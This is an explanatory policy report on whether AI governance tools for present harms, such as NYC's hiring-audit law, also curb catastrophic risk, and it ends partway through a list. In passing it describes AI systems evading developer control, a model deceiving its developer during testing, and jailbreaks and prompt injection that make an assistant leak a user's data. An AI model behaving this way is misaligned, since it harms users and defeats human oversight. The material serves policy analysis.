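# Whether governance tools built for present AI harms also reduce catastrophic risk

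## What are these tools, and what counts as catastrophic risk?

AI governance consists of the laws, official rules and company practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of the tools now in use address present harms, meaning those that AI products already cause, such as a hiring program that favours men, a face-recognition company that collects people's photographs without asking, or a chatbot that encourages a teenager to hurt himself. A newer, smaller group of laws addresses the risk that a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, will contribute to a disaster.

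Public debate often fails to distinguish present AI harms from catastrophic risk. American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers (Curl and Rozenshtein 2026). The primer notes that the press describes both Colorado's AI Act and California's SB 53 as landmark AI legislation, though the Colorado act deals with biased automated decisions and SB 53 with catastrophes from frontier models. A legislator could easily conclude that one law covers everything. Whether tools built for present harms also reduce catastrophic risk depends on what each tool does and what counts as a catastrophe.

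### Six kinds of tool

In an audit, someone other than the team that built an AI system checks the system, or the company behind it, against stated criteria. An auditor of a hiring tool might compare the rates at which it recommends men and women. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on advanced AI, uses the word for reviews by a company's own staff as well as by outsiders, so a review called an audit may not be independent of the company.

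An impact assessment is a structured document, written before or during a system's use, that identifies who the system could harm and what its owner will do about it. A benefits office that wants software to flag suspicious claims would record which claimants the software might wrongly cut off, how staff would notice, and how a claimant could appeal. Colorado's legislature required impact assessments in its 2024 AI act.

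Companies send incident reports to a regulator or a shared database to describe events that caused harm or nearly did. American agencies already collect them for medical devices, self-driving car crashes, and near misses in aviation. An AI incident report might be a notice that a diagnostic tool has started giving dangerous misdiagnoses, so that other hospitals can check theirs. Curl and Rozenshtein think the main difficulty is deciding what counts as an incident when one system does many unrelated jobs.

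A transparency duty requires a company to disclose something it could otherwise keep to itself. Employers in New York City, for example, must give job applicants who live there ten business days' notice that an automated tool will assess them, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). A chatbot maker might have to publish how it tested its product.

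Liability rules determine who pays when somebody gets hurt. For example, the parents of a sixteen-year-old have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts. Any payment would come after the injury, but the prospect of paying gives other companies a reason to take care beforehand.

Finally, a risk-tiered law sorts AI systems by how much harm they could do and sets stricter requirements for the more dangerous ones. It would set many requirements for software that decides who receives benefits, but few or none for a chatbot that suggests recipes. The best-known example is the EU AI Act, which has a separate class for the most advanced general-purpose models.

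Laws often combine these tools. New York's hiring law requires both an audit and transparency. Privacy and consumer-protection laws, many of them older than modern AI, add other duties. For example, California has amended its privacy act to make clear that it covers personal information in an AI system's output.

### Where catastrophe begins

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The full text, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database entry for the act, adds two conditions. The model's training must have taken more than 10^26 computing operations. And the incident must involve the model doing at least one of these things:

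- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

California's threshold of 50 deaths is low by the standards of some academic work. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) reserves "catastrophic" for harm on the scale of several million deaths, tens of thousands of times California's number, or severe disruption of the global social and political order. The anthrax letters of 2001, which Chin gives as a historical parallel for a biological attack, killed five people and infected 17, so they would fall short of even California's threshold on casualties. The choice of threshold affects whether existing tools can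 be said to reduce catastrophic risk, since a tool might be useful at California's threshold but not at Chin's. Regulators have long experience with accidents that kill 50 people, in aviation for example, and almost none with accidents that kill millions.

There is also less evidence for catastrophic risks than for present harms. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysis that legislators received before the final votes, lists bias, privacy violations and deepfakes among the risks that already have real effects. It treats mass harm by malicious users and loss of human control as less established and still debated by scientists.

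The most direct form of catastrophe is misuse. In Chin's account of a biological attack, a developer builds and releases a tool that can help design pathogens, a malicious person gets access to it, that person designs, produces and releases an agent, and people fall ill and die. Safeguards can act early on this path, by limiting what the tool can do, or late, by making the outbreak smaller. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A cyberattack follows a similar path, except that every step can happen on computers and the damage depends heavily on the target. SB 53 covers help with a biological weapon even if a human directs every step, but it covers cyberattacks only if a model carries them out without meaningful supervision.

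Loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for it. The system must be capable of undermining human control, it must tend to use that capability harmfully, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity, such as a cloud platform where it can start new machines. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction a plausible result, while others consider the whole scenario implausible. SB 53 is looser about control, since a model that escapes its developer's control for only a few hours can qualify, but it is stricter about harm, since the episode must be one that could reach the casualty or damage threshold.

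Catastrophe can also come through gradual accumulation, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until it can no longer absorb a shock. In Chin's example, capable AI spreads through the economy because it is useful, and the people it displaces from paid work lose the means to support themselves and much of their say over their own lives. The change can't be traced to a single system or event. Chin compares it with the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, which was made possible by a years-long move to automated trading. One large sell order set off high-frequency trading algorithms, and almost $1 trillion of market value vanished and largely returned within half an hour.

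SB 53's "single incident" wording excludes most catastrophes that build up gradually, so the act is an incomplete measure of catastrophic risk. Tools for present harms address the small, repeated injuries that can accumulate into such catastrophes. They may therefore be better suited to gradual catastrophes than to the kinds California's definition includes.

### Three ways a tool could carry over

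A tool built to address present harms carries over if it also lowers catastrophic risk, which it can do in three quite different ways.

Some rules written for present harms also apply to catastrophic ones without changes. California's AB 316, passed in 2025, stops a defendant from escaping a lawsuit by arguing that an AI agent acted autonomously. It applies regardless of the size of the harm, whether a shopping assistant overcharges a customer or a frontier model breaks into a hospital's network.

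Other tools, such as incident reporting, need a different trigger or a wider scope before they can help reduce catastrophic risk. A duty to report injuries to users would miss a model that deceives its developer during testing but injures nobody. SB 53 still sets a deadline for telling a public body, and changes which events must be reported. But if a legislature changes who must act, when, and about what, it has written a new tool under an old name, and the old tool's record is weak evidence of how the new one will perform.

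A tool can also help indirectly, by giving regulators skills, evidence and legal powers that they later use on larger dangers. Bengio and colleagues observe that some public institutions struggle to build enough technical capacity to engage with AI research, so an agency that has spent five years questioning AI companies on any subject could have a head start. Because almost any regulation teaches somebody something, this kind of benefit is the easiest to claim, but it is also the hardest to check. Supporting the claim requires evidence that an agency gained staff, data or powers, and that these suit the new problem. Experience comparing hiring rates, for example, does little to prepare an agency to judge whether a model can help someone culture a virus.

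### Four tests

Whether a tool built for present harms also reduces catastrophic risk depends largely on whether it reaches the developer, acts before the harm occurs, provides any information about rare, severe events, and carries a consequence that changes behaviour.

The developer matters because it controls the training that produces dangerous capabilities. A bank that licenses a model to answer customers' questions can do little to find out whether the same model can write malware. But Curl and Rozenshtein, who divide the AI industry into seven stages from chip makers to end users, point out that rules for the companies that deploy AI can be more precise, since those companies know what people are doing with it. They add that few capabilities are dangerous in every context. Detailed knowledge of viruses, for example, also helps vaccine makers. Their argument is strongest for harms like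 bias, which depend on the setting. It is weaker when one misuse anywhere could kill thousands, because then every deployer would have to prevent such misuse.

Whether a tool acts before or after a harm matters more when the harm is harder to reverse. Compensation can partly make up for a lost job offer, but it does much less for a victim who has died, and a company that causes a large enough disaster may not have the money to pay. Prevention, however, requires someone to predict the harm, and for a general-purpose technology a rule based on such predictions can easily be too broad.

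If a system runs 1,000 times without a disaster, we can be 95% confident only that the chance of disaster is below about 0.3% per run. That limit is too high to be reassuring for a model that people use millions of times a day. Tools that count past outcomes therefore provide almost no information about events that have not happened yet. Deliberate searches for the worst case are more informative, but Bengio and colleagues warn that finding nothing does not show that the risk is low, particularly if the searchers had limited access or resources.

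Curl and Rozenshtein assess consequences by asking whether anyone can observe compliance, whether an agency has the authority, expertise and budget to enforce the rule, and whether the penalty is large enough to deter. They cite a finding from criminology that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity, so a small fine that violators always face may deter more than a huge one they almost never face.

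A tool doesn't have to pass all four tests to be useful against catastrophic risk. Incident reports, for example, are written only after something has gone wrong, but they can still prevent a larger failure later. A tool that fails every test would need a strong case for indirect benefits.

New York City, for example, has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool recommends 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 30% divided by 40%, or 0.75. The auditor repeats this for race and for combinations of race and sex, and the employer publishes a summary.

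The law makes the employer responsible, not the developer. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection states that the vendor is not responsible for an audit. A vendor may commission one voluntarily, and has a commercial reason to if its customers keep asking for one.

The audit does better on timing. It must come before the employer uses the tool, but it normally runs on historical data, which are records of real candidates the tool has already assessed. An employer using the tool for the first time can rely on other employers' records, so some applicants will normally have been assessed before the audit takes place. That may be tolerable for hiring bias, because the harm is repeated and an early audit protects later applicants, but it would be absurd to wait for real cases before auditing a tool that could contribute to a biological attack.

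The audit provides no information about rare, severe events, and it was not designed to. The ratios are averages over many ordinary decisions, and the auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Among 1,000 applicants, for example, the auditor could exclude a group of 19.

The consequences are weak. An employer must have an audit done but need not act on a bad result, although separate discrimination laws still apply. Penalties for breaking the audit law start at $500 for a first violation, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only nineteen published audits in the law's first six months. Because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, outsiders can hardly tell compliance from avoidance, and the low count does not prove mass evasion. In December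 2025 the New York State Comptroller judged the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). That finding also weakens the case that the law indirectly helps reduce catastrophic risk, since an agency that has trouble checking hiring audits has not yet built much skill it could apply to frontier models.

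## Why might the tools carry over, and why might they not?

New York's hiring law is only one example, and a weak one. People who work on AI policy disagree widely about such tools in general. Some think that liability, audits and human oversight make every kind of AI safer, including frontier models. Others want separate rules for frontier models, or doubt that the tools protect even job applicants. Still others reject the division between present harms and catastrophes, or would focus less on controlling models and more on preparing society for them.

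### Shared tools for both kinds of harm

In the one-page *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, endorses policies designed for present harms. Its argument requires that present harms and catastrophic risks come from the same companies, and often from the same choices about data, design and testing. It also requires that rules written for present harms change those choices. If both are true, laws that make companies more careful about bias also make them more careful about catastrophic risks.

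The center applies this reasoning to three policies. Better liability law would help victims of misinformation and algorithmic bias get redress, and would give companies a reason to consider safety early. Closer scrutiny of training data could reduce bias and might prevent goal misspecification, where developers train a system towards a target that differs from what they want. It could also slow research on AI capabilities, which the center thinks is moving dangerously fast. Human oversight would let a person override a biased decision or shut down a hazardous system before it does harm.

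On liability and scrutiny, the center quotes a brief by the AI Now Institute, a research group that mostly studies present harms and the power of technology companies. The institute warns against letting the developer of a general-purpose model escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer, because the companies that build on the model lack the resources and access to reduce all its risks. The center considers such agreement between the two camps useful in itself because it makes a proposal easier to put into practice.

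*Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) is more detailed. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published it weeks after its open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest AI experiments. The paper recommends that independent auditors certify powerful general-purpose models, and any system likely to affect people's rights, before anyone deploys them. One auditing regime would thus cover both a credit-scoring program that discriminates and a model that could help make weapons. Developers of general-purpose AI would face strict liability and would pay for harm even if they had been careful. National agencies would record AI incidents, such as a wrongful arrest caused by face recognition.

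But the institute does not think shared tools would be enough, although it strongly supports them. It also asks for controls that have no counterpart among the tools for present harms. Governments would require a risk assessment before anyone could access large amounts of computing power, and AI chips would alert regulators to unauthorised training runs.

The premise about common origins holds for general-purpose models, but the other premise often fails. A company that fears a discrimination lawsuit can fix its hiring product without learning whether the underlying model can help someone make a weapon. The AI Now Institute, whose brief the center quotes with approval, argued in a 2023 text on algorithmic accountability that human oversight is typically superficial, because people tend to defer to the system, and that it can help managers evade responsibility. If an official rarely overrules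 a program on a single benefits claim, an operator watching thousands of fast automated actions is unlikely to do better.

### Separate rules for frontier models

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that frontier models pose three problems that most other software does not, and that rules for particular uses or industries cannot solve them.

One reason the tools might not carry over is known as the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular abilities, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have appeared suddenly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are, but the problem doesn't depend entirely on them, because nobody can test a general-purpose model on every possible task, and its abilities keep growing after release. Users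 train it further on their own data, connect it to other software, or find better ways to prompt it. Telling a model to reason step by step can significantly improve its answers. An assessment made before release may therefore describe a weaker system than the one people are using a year later.

The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably stop a released model from causing harm. Users find "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Attackers can hide instructions in an email, so that an AI assistant reading it sends them the user's private data. The same ability may also be useful or harmful depending on facts the developer cannot see, such as whether a model's persuasive writing will be used for advertising or propaganda.

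The proliferation problem is that models spread. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one costs far less, so many more people can misuse a model than could build one. In February 2023, Meta let approved researchers download the weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) of its LLaMA model. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites. Thieves can also take a model before its release, when rules for products and their users do not yet apply.

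These problems weaken any rule that depends on knowing who will use a model and for what. A regulator can inspect a hospital or bank that uses a model, but not a criminal who has a stolen copy. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that industry-specific rules are valuable but will probably leave some of the most severe risks unaddressed. They want safety standards for frontier developers, reporting that lets regulators see what those developers are doing, and enforcement, possibly through licences. They also suggest identifying the relevant models by how much computation was used to train them, and mention 10^26 operations, the figure California later used in SB 53.

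This position is closer to the Center for AI Safety's than it first appears. The minimum standards that Anderljung and colleagues propose include risk assessments before deployment and scrutiny by outside experts. These are impact assessments and audits with new content. They also say that present risks need urgent action, which frontier rules should complement. The two sides mostly disagree about whether the existing versions of the tools are enough.

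The best reply comes from an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University. It distinguishes a hazard, the possibility of future harm, from the harm itself, and argues that making one component less hazardous may not reduce harm. For example, a developer can train a chatbot to refuse forbidden requests, but that training becomes less effective during the very long conversations some users have. Car makers face a similar problem and already have to design for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles, even if a contract forbids it. The essay recommends that the organisations deploying AI assess particular uses, with help from outsiders who understand the harm in question. That is convincing for a chatbot that endangers a vulnerable user, but much less so for a stolen model, which has no responsible deployer to make the assessment.

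### Weak tools that protect the companies

Both positions assume that audits and assessments work reasonably well against the harms they were built for. AI Now challenges this assumption in its text on algorithmic accountability.

An audit needs a standard, but nobody has settled which harms count or how to measure them. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law for online platforms, requires audits for risks to fundamental rights, but it leaves auditors and companies so much discretion that they can confine an audit to the least threatening issues. The consulting firm Deloitte has already proposed using its own methods.

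Companies have also helped lead the design of the tools. Microsoft, Google, Meta, IBM and Amazon launched internal programmes, and the US Chamber of Commerce told Congress in 2022 that it preferred voluntary frameworks to prescriptive rules.

The tools are procedural. They require a company to inspect, document or disclose what it does, but not to stop doing it. A rich company can pay to comply and carry on as before, while politicians who feel they have dealt with the problem lose interest in bans or competition law.

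AI Now's argument also matters for mass-casualty disasters, although it was not writing about them here. If the tools mainly produce paperwork, applying them to frontier models will produce more of it, and a reassuring certificate for a dangerous model could be worse than no certificate. The worry about company influence also applies to the proposals for separate rules. *Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although the paper notes that authorship does not imply an employer's endorsement.

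AI Now's own examples suggest that the weakness may lie more in vague, company-led audits than in auditing itself. AI Now contrasts broad audits with narrower inspections by regulators, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of the travel site Trivago and the British privacy regulator's investigation of the face-recognition company Clearview AI. These regulators checked for breaches of a clear legal standard, and such inspections can draw on other evidence, including testimony from executives.

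Later in 2023, AI Now and two other groups proposed Zero Trust AI Governance. According to *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), it would give independent auditors full access to a developer's data and require developers to report serious risks quickly. These are stronger versions of the same tools. The paper compares the proposal with Anderljung and colleagues' plan and three others. Most of the five depend on skilled staff and sound procedures, but they differ on which techniques best reduce risk.

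### Ordinary harms that add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh rejects the assumption, shared by all these arguments, that present harms and catastrophes are different things. Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risk, in which one overwhelming event causes the catastrophe, from accumulative risk, the gradual weakening of society that Chin also describes.

The argument assumes that harms interact, so that fraud, surveillance and job losses together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. It also assumes that societies have a breaking point. If both assumptions are right, privacy and anti-discrimination laws already help prevent catastrophe because they keep society further from that point.

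Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describe one way this could happen. Workers can withhold their labour, customers can spend their money elsewhere, and citizens can vote. These powers limit governments and companies because economies and states need people's work and consent. As AI substitutes for people, these limits may weaken without any single dramatic event.

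Their late-2025 survey of 272 AI experts gives the idea some support. The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 11% for AI-related inequality and unemployment and 12% for environmental harm, even if governments and companies take practical steps. But the survey counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to something like democracy. A loss of $100 billion, spread over five years and many countries, might not bring any society near collapse. The figures show that the experts think ordinary harms could become very large, but they don't show that these harms accumulate towards a breaking point.

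The tools also match the theory poorly, because accumulative risk comes from totals and interactions, while most tools cover one product or one injury at a time. A thousand employers could each pass a bias audit while together eliminating the jobs they were screening for. Accumulative risk is a good reason to enforce present-harm laws well, but it does not make those laws adequate against sudden attacks.

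### Resilience instead of control

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, focus less on the model itself. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations change more slowly and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, attempts to keep dangerous capabilities from every malicious user will sometimes fail, and society will need defences that still work when that happens. Alignment, which means getting a model to act as people intend, is only one of the defences they favour. They call resilience the most neglected and want it to become central.

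Two of the three had set out the underlying view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay that compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the idea that AI is something like a separate species. They do not use "normal" to mean that AI's effects will be small.

Hurricane Katrina, an example from the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, shows why resilience could matter so much. After a levee broke in New Orleans, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood-control system. But depleted public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths, and better flood control doesn't fix those problems. Safeguards on a frontier model are like the levee. If they failed, hospitals with spare beds, rapid vaccine production and well-maintained software would limit the damage.

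On this view, incident reporting looks more promising than audits before release, because a warning about a new kind of cyberattack can help a power company prepare no matter which AI model the attackers used.

The main objection is that resilience may limit further harm but act too late to prevent irreversible losses. Saeri and colleagues argue that measures by the organisations and people who use AI would come too late or be too small for some of the most severe risks. The experts they surveyed assigned the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

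It is also harder than it was to argue that societal resilience is neglected. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion for work on it. That much money could make a difference, but a pledge does not protect anyone until the work is done.

### What experts expect to work

The positions differ on which measures would reduce risk, so specialists' views on individual measures are useful. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 experts to take a survey for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* and received complete answers from 76. Their fields were AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

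The experts considered 27 measures that developers of large general-purpose models could take. They said whether each would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The survey therefore covers both a standard present harm, bias, and a standard route to catastrophe, the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The table lists the eight measures that did best overall and gives the share of experts who agreed that each would work in its lowest- and highest-scoring risk areas.

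| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70% | 91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70% | 86% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66% | 75% |
| Outside review of a developer's testing | 63% | 83% |
| Independent audit before release | 62% | 87% |
| Risk committees and similar company structures | 59% | 79% |
| Outside limits on risk that trigger a halt | 51% | 78% |
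| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51% | 84% |

At least 62% of the experts thought that audits would work against each risk, including bias and weapons risks. Clear majorities also thought that incident reports and risk assessments would work against both. Almost two-thirds of the experts included independent audits among the ten measures they would combine. At least 91% of them considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible.

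The experts in the survey thought that tools designed for frontier models would also reduce bias, but this is little evidence about whether tools designed to reduce bias also reduce catastrophic risk. The audit described in the survey examined a frontier model's safety and allowed auditors to retrain the model as part of their tests, which is very different from New York's comparison of hiring rates.

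Uuk and colleagues also told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that a competent regulator supervised it. These conditions are missing in New York. Several participants objected that effectiveness depended heavily on such "ifs". The percentages also don't show how much risk a measure would remove, since experts who expected a slight reduction and experts who expected a huge one could all agree that it would work.

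The sample is also a limitation. Every participant rated all four areas, but only about 12 of the 76 specialised in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. 8% worked in industry, while 38% were AI safety experts, who may be unusually worried about these models. The three lead authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, which had called for mandatory audits the year before. The experts may still be right, but their answers are informed guesses about ideal versions of the tools.

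The newer survey by Saeri and colleagues is larger and had three rounds, in which experts saw one another's reasons and could revise their ratings. It compared a future in which organisations add no new protections with one in which they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". In the second scenario, the average estimated probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous AI capabilities, from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from about 17% to 7% for reckless competition between developers.

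The surveyed experts think action would help a good deal but still leave a large risk. But the survey didn't specify what the efforts would be. One expert may have imagined licences for frontier models and another better enforcement of privacy law, so we can't tell from the results which tools would produce the improvement.

### Do the two agendas compete?

Even if a tool serves both purposes, campaigns about present harms and about catastrophe might still compete for money, staff and political attention. Critics of catastrophic-risk campaigns often say so. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

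*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyses the complaint that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Such talk supposedly does this by increasing hype and investment, making technology executives more prominent, and encouraging companies to steer public debate towards the future. For each effect, the paper examines whether it is real, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it distracts anyone from present harms. It accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could be a distraction, but notes that companies' recent communications show strong concern about immediate harms, which can damage their brands.

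The best direct test of whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts from present harms looks at public concern. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits, and then reported their concerns. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms, which remained the greater concern. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

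That is good evidence against a simple version of the complaint. But people can worry about two things without worrying less about either, while a legislature has limited time and an agency has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. The experiments cannot show whether that happens inside institutions.

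Evidence about institutions is patchier, but most of it does not suggest a direct trade-off. Concern about extinction from AI rose sharply in spring 2023. That August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. In November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations plan grants months ahead, so a slower shift might not show in these figures, but funding for this work did not collapse immediately.

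Staff cuts do not fit the complaint well either. Twitter dissolved its AI ethics team after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, and Microsoft laid off its AI ethics and society team in March 2023, both before concern about extinction surged. The Future of Life Institute cited news of such cuts as a sign that companies were neglecting safeguards, using a setback for one camp to argue for rules that both camps wanted.

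Politicians have sometimes addressed present harms and catastrophic risks together, and sometimes focused mostly on one. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models. California enacted both SB 53 and AB 316 in 2025. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions about risks concerned catastrophic or related dangers, and only one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international and national processes were better suited to those subjects.

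A trade-off is most likely inside a regulator, where an investigator assigned to frontier models cannot also investigate complaints about hiring software. The New York agency already had trouble handling such complaints, so asking it to oversee frontier models too, without more staff, would probably weaken its work on both.

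## Can audits built to find bias also find catastrophic dangers?

A bias auditor measures a problem that someone has already defined, but an auditor looking for catastrophic dangers in a frontier model must also search for problems that nobody has thought to measure. Researchers have studied bias audits for years and found one clear success and many disappointments, while audits of whole frontier AI companies have barely begun.

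### How a bias audit works

The auditor begins with a fixed measure. Under New York's Local Law 144, this is the impact ratio, which compares groups' selection rates or, for tools that give scores, the share of each group that scores above the median. The law also specifies the groups, by sex and race. The auditor then calculates the ratios from a sample of the tool's decisions and can compare them with a threshold.

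Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group. But Local Law 144 sets no threshold, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*.

Bias audits suit harms that occur often. A few hundred decisions can reveal that a tool rejects too many women, and a second auditor with the same data should get the same answer. But much still depends on the auditor's judgement. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's rules don't specify how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

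### When naming companies worked

The best evidence that audits can improve AI products comes from face analysis. Gender Shades tested commercial software from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It found the most errors for darker-skinned women, and it named the companies.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the companies' software in August 2018 on the same photographs of members of parliament. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The new versions' error rates were 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower for darker-skinned women and 5.72 to 8.3 points lower overall. The paper also tested software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, and found error rates for darker-skinned women of 31.37% for Amazon and 22.5% for Kairos.

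The contrast suggests that bad publicity helped, but doesn't prove it. The first audit didn't measure Amazon and Kairos, so they may have been improving too.

The circumstances were also favourable. The researchers didn't need the companies' permission, because customers could already buy access to the software. They could express the problem as a single number, and fixing it made the product better for customers. Catastrophic dangers are harder to expose this way. Outsiders can't buy access to a model that its developer has not released, and a detailed public account of how a model helps with weapons could help an attacker. A developer also may not want to remove a dangerous ability that is valuable, such as finding flaws in software.

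### New York's missing audits

Local Law 144 was an attempt to make this kind of exposure routine. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the plan was that job-seekers would read the audits and their choices would push employers towards less biased software.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers in the months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports (about 5% of the sample) and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants (about 3%).

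The low count doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, since employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies if, for example, an employer gives the tool's score more weight than any other factor, so two employers could use identical software and have different duties. Some employers may also have emailed the notice instead of posting it.

An employer with a bad result also has a reason not to publish it. The penalty for not publishing could in theory reach $547,500 a year, but a published ratio might help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. That may mean the tools were fair, or that employers with worse results didn't publish them.

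Gerchick and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 and concluded that the audits were inadequate as evaluations of bias. Some auditors had used made-up applicants with randomly generated scores. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing.

Missing data can change the result a lot. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, which gives the women an impact ratio of 0.8. Another 50 people applied without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, and their impact ratio would fall to about 0.53. If the tool had selected all 50, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The worst case is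 unlikely, but the share was still 28% when they assumed the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the rest.

The city missed many of these problems. Its enforcement agency found one violation in 32 companies' published audits, while the State Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits, according to DLA Piper. The Comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the hotline advised one caller to complain to the employer. Their firm sells bias audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement. They report that the agency fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

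The agency may now be better able to check hiring audits. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), it has a larger budget, more staff, a new division for research and data analysis, and a new commissioner who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Algorithmic decision-making is one of the commissioner's early priorities.

### Searching without a list

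An audit for dangerous capabilities starts from an outcome that people fear, such as a model helping someone carry out a serious cyberattack. The auditor recruits people who understand it, such as security specialists or biologists. They run prepared tests and then improvise, following up partial successes and combining small weaknesses. Companies already hire "penetration testers" to attack their computer networks in much the same way.

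*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains why auditors need access to more than the public product. They need versions of the model without safeguards to see what could happen if the safeguards fail, and they may need models that the company uses only internally. They also need company records and interviews with staff to check that the model they tested is the one in use and that the company followed its own rules when releasing it.

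A hiring audit is finished once the auditor has calculated every ratio, but a team that spends three weeks testing for catastrophic dangers and finds none might have found one with another week.

Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. Nobody can say whether this prevented a disaster, but it shows that outside testers can find problems a developer has missed while there is still time to fix them.

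The two kinds of audit also need different resources. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model's internal workings each "auditor" could see, how many questions it could ask and how large it was, which stood for computing power. The auditors had three tasks:

- **Measuring bias.** They estimated the gap between two groups in the predictions of simple models. More questions and more computing power helped more than seeing inside the model.
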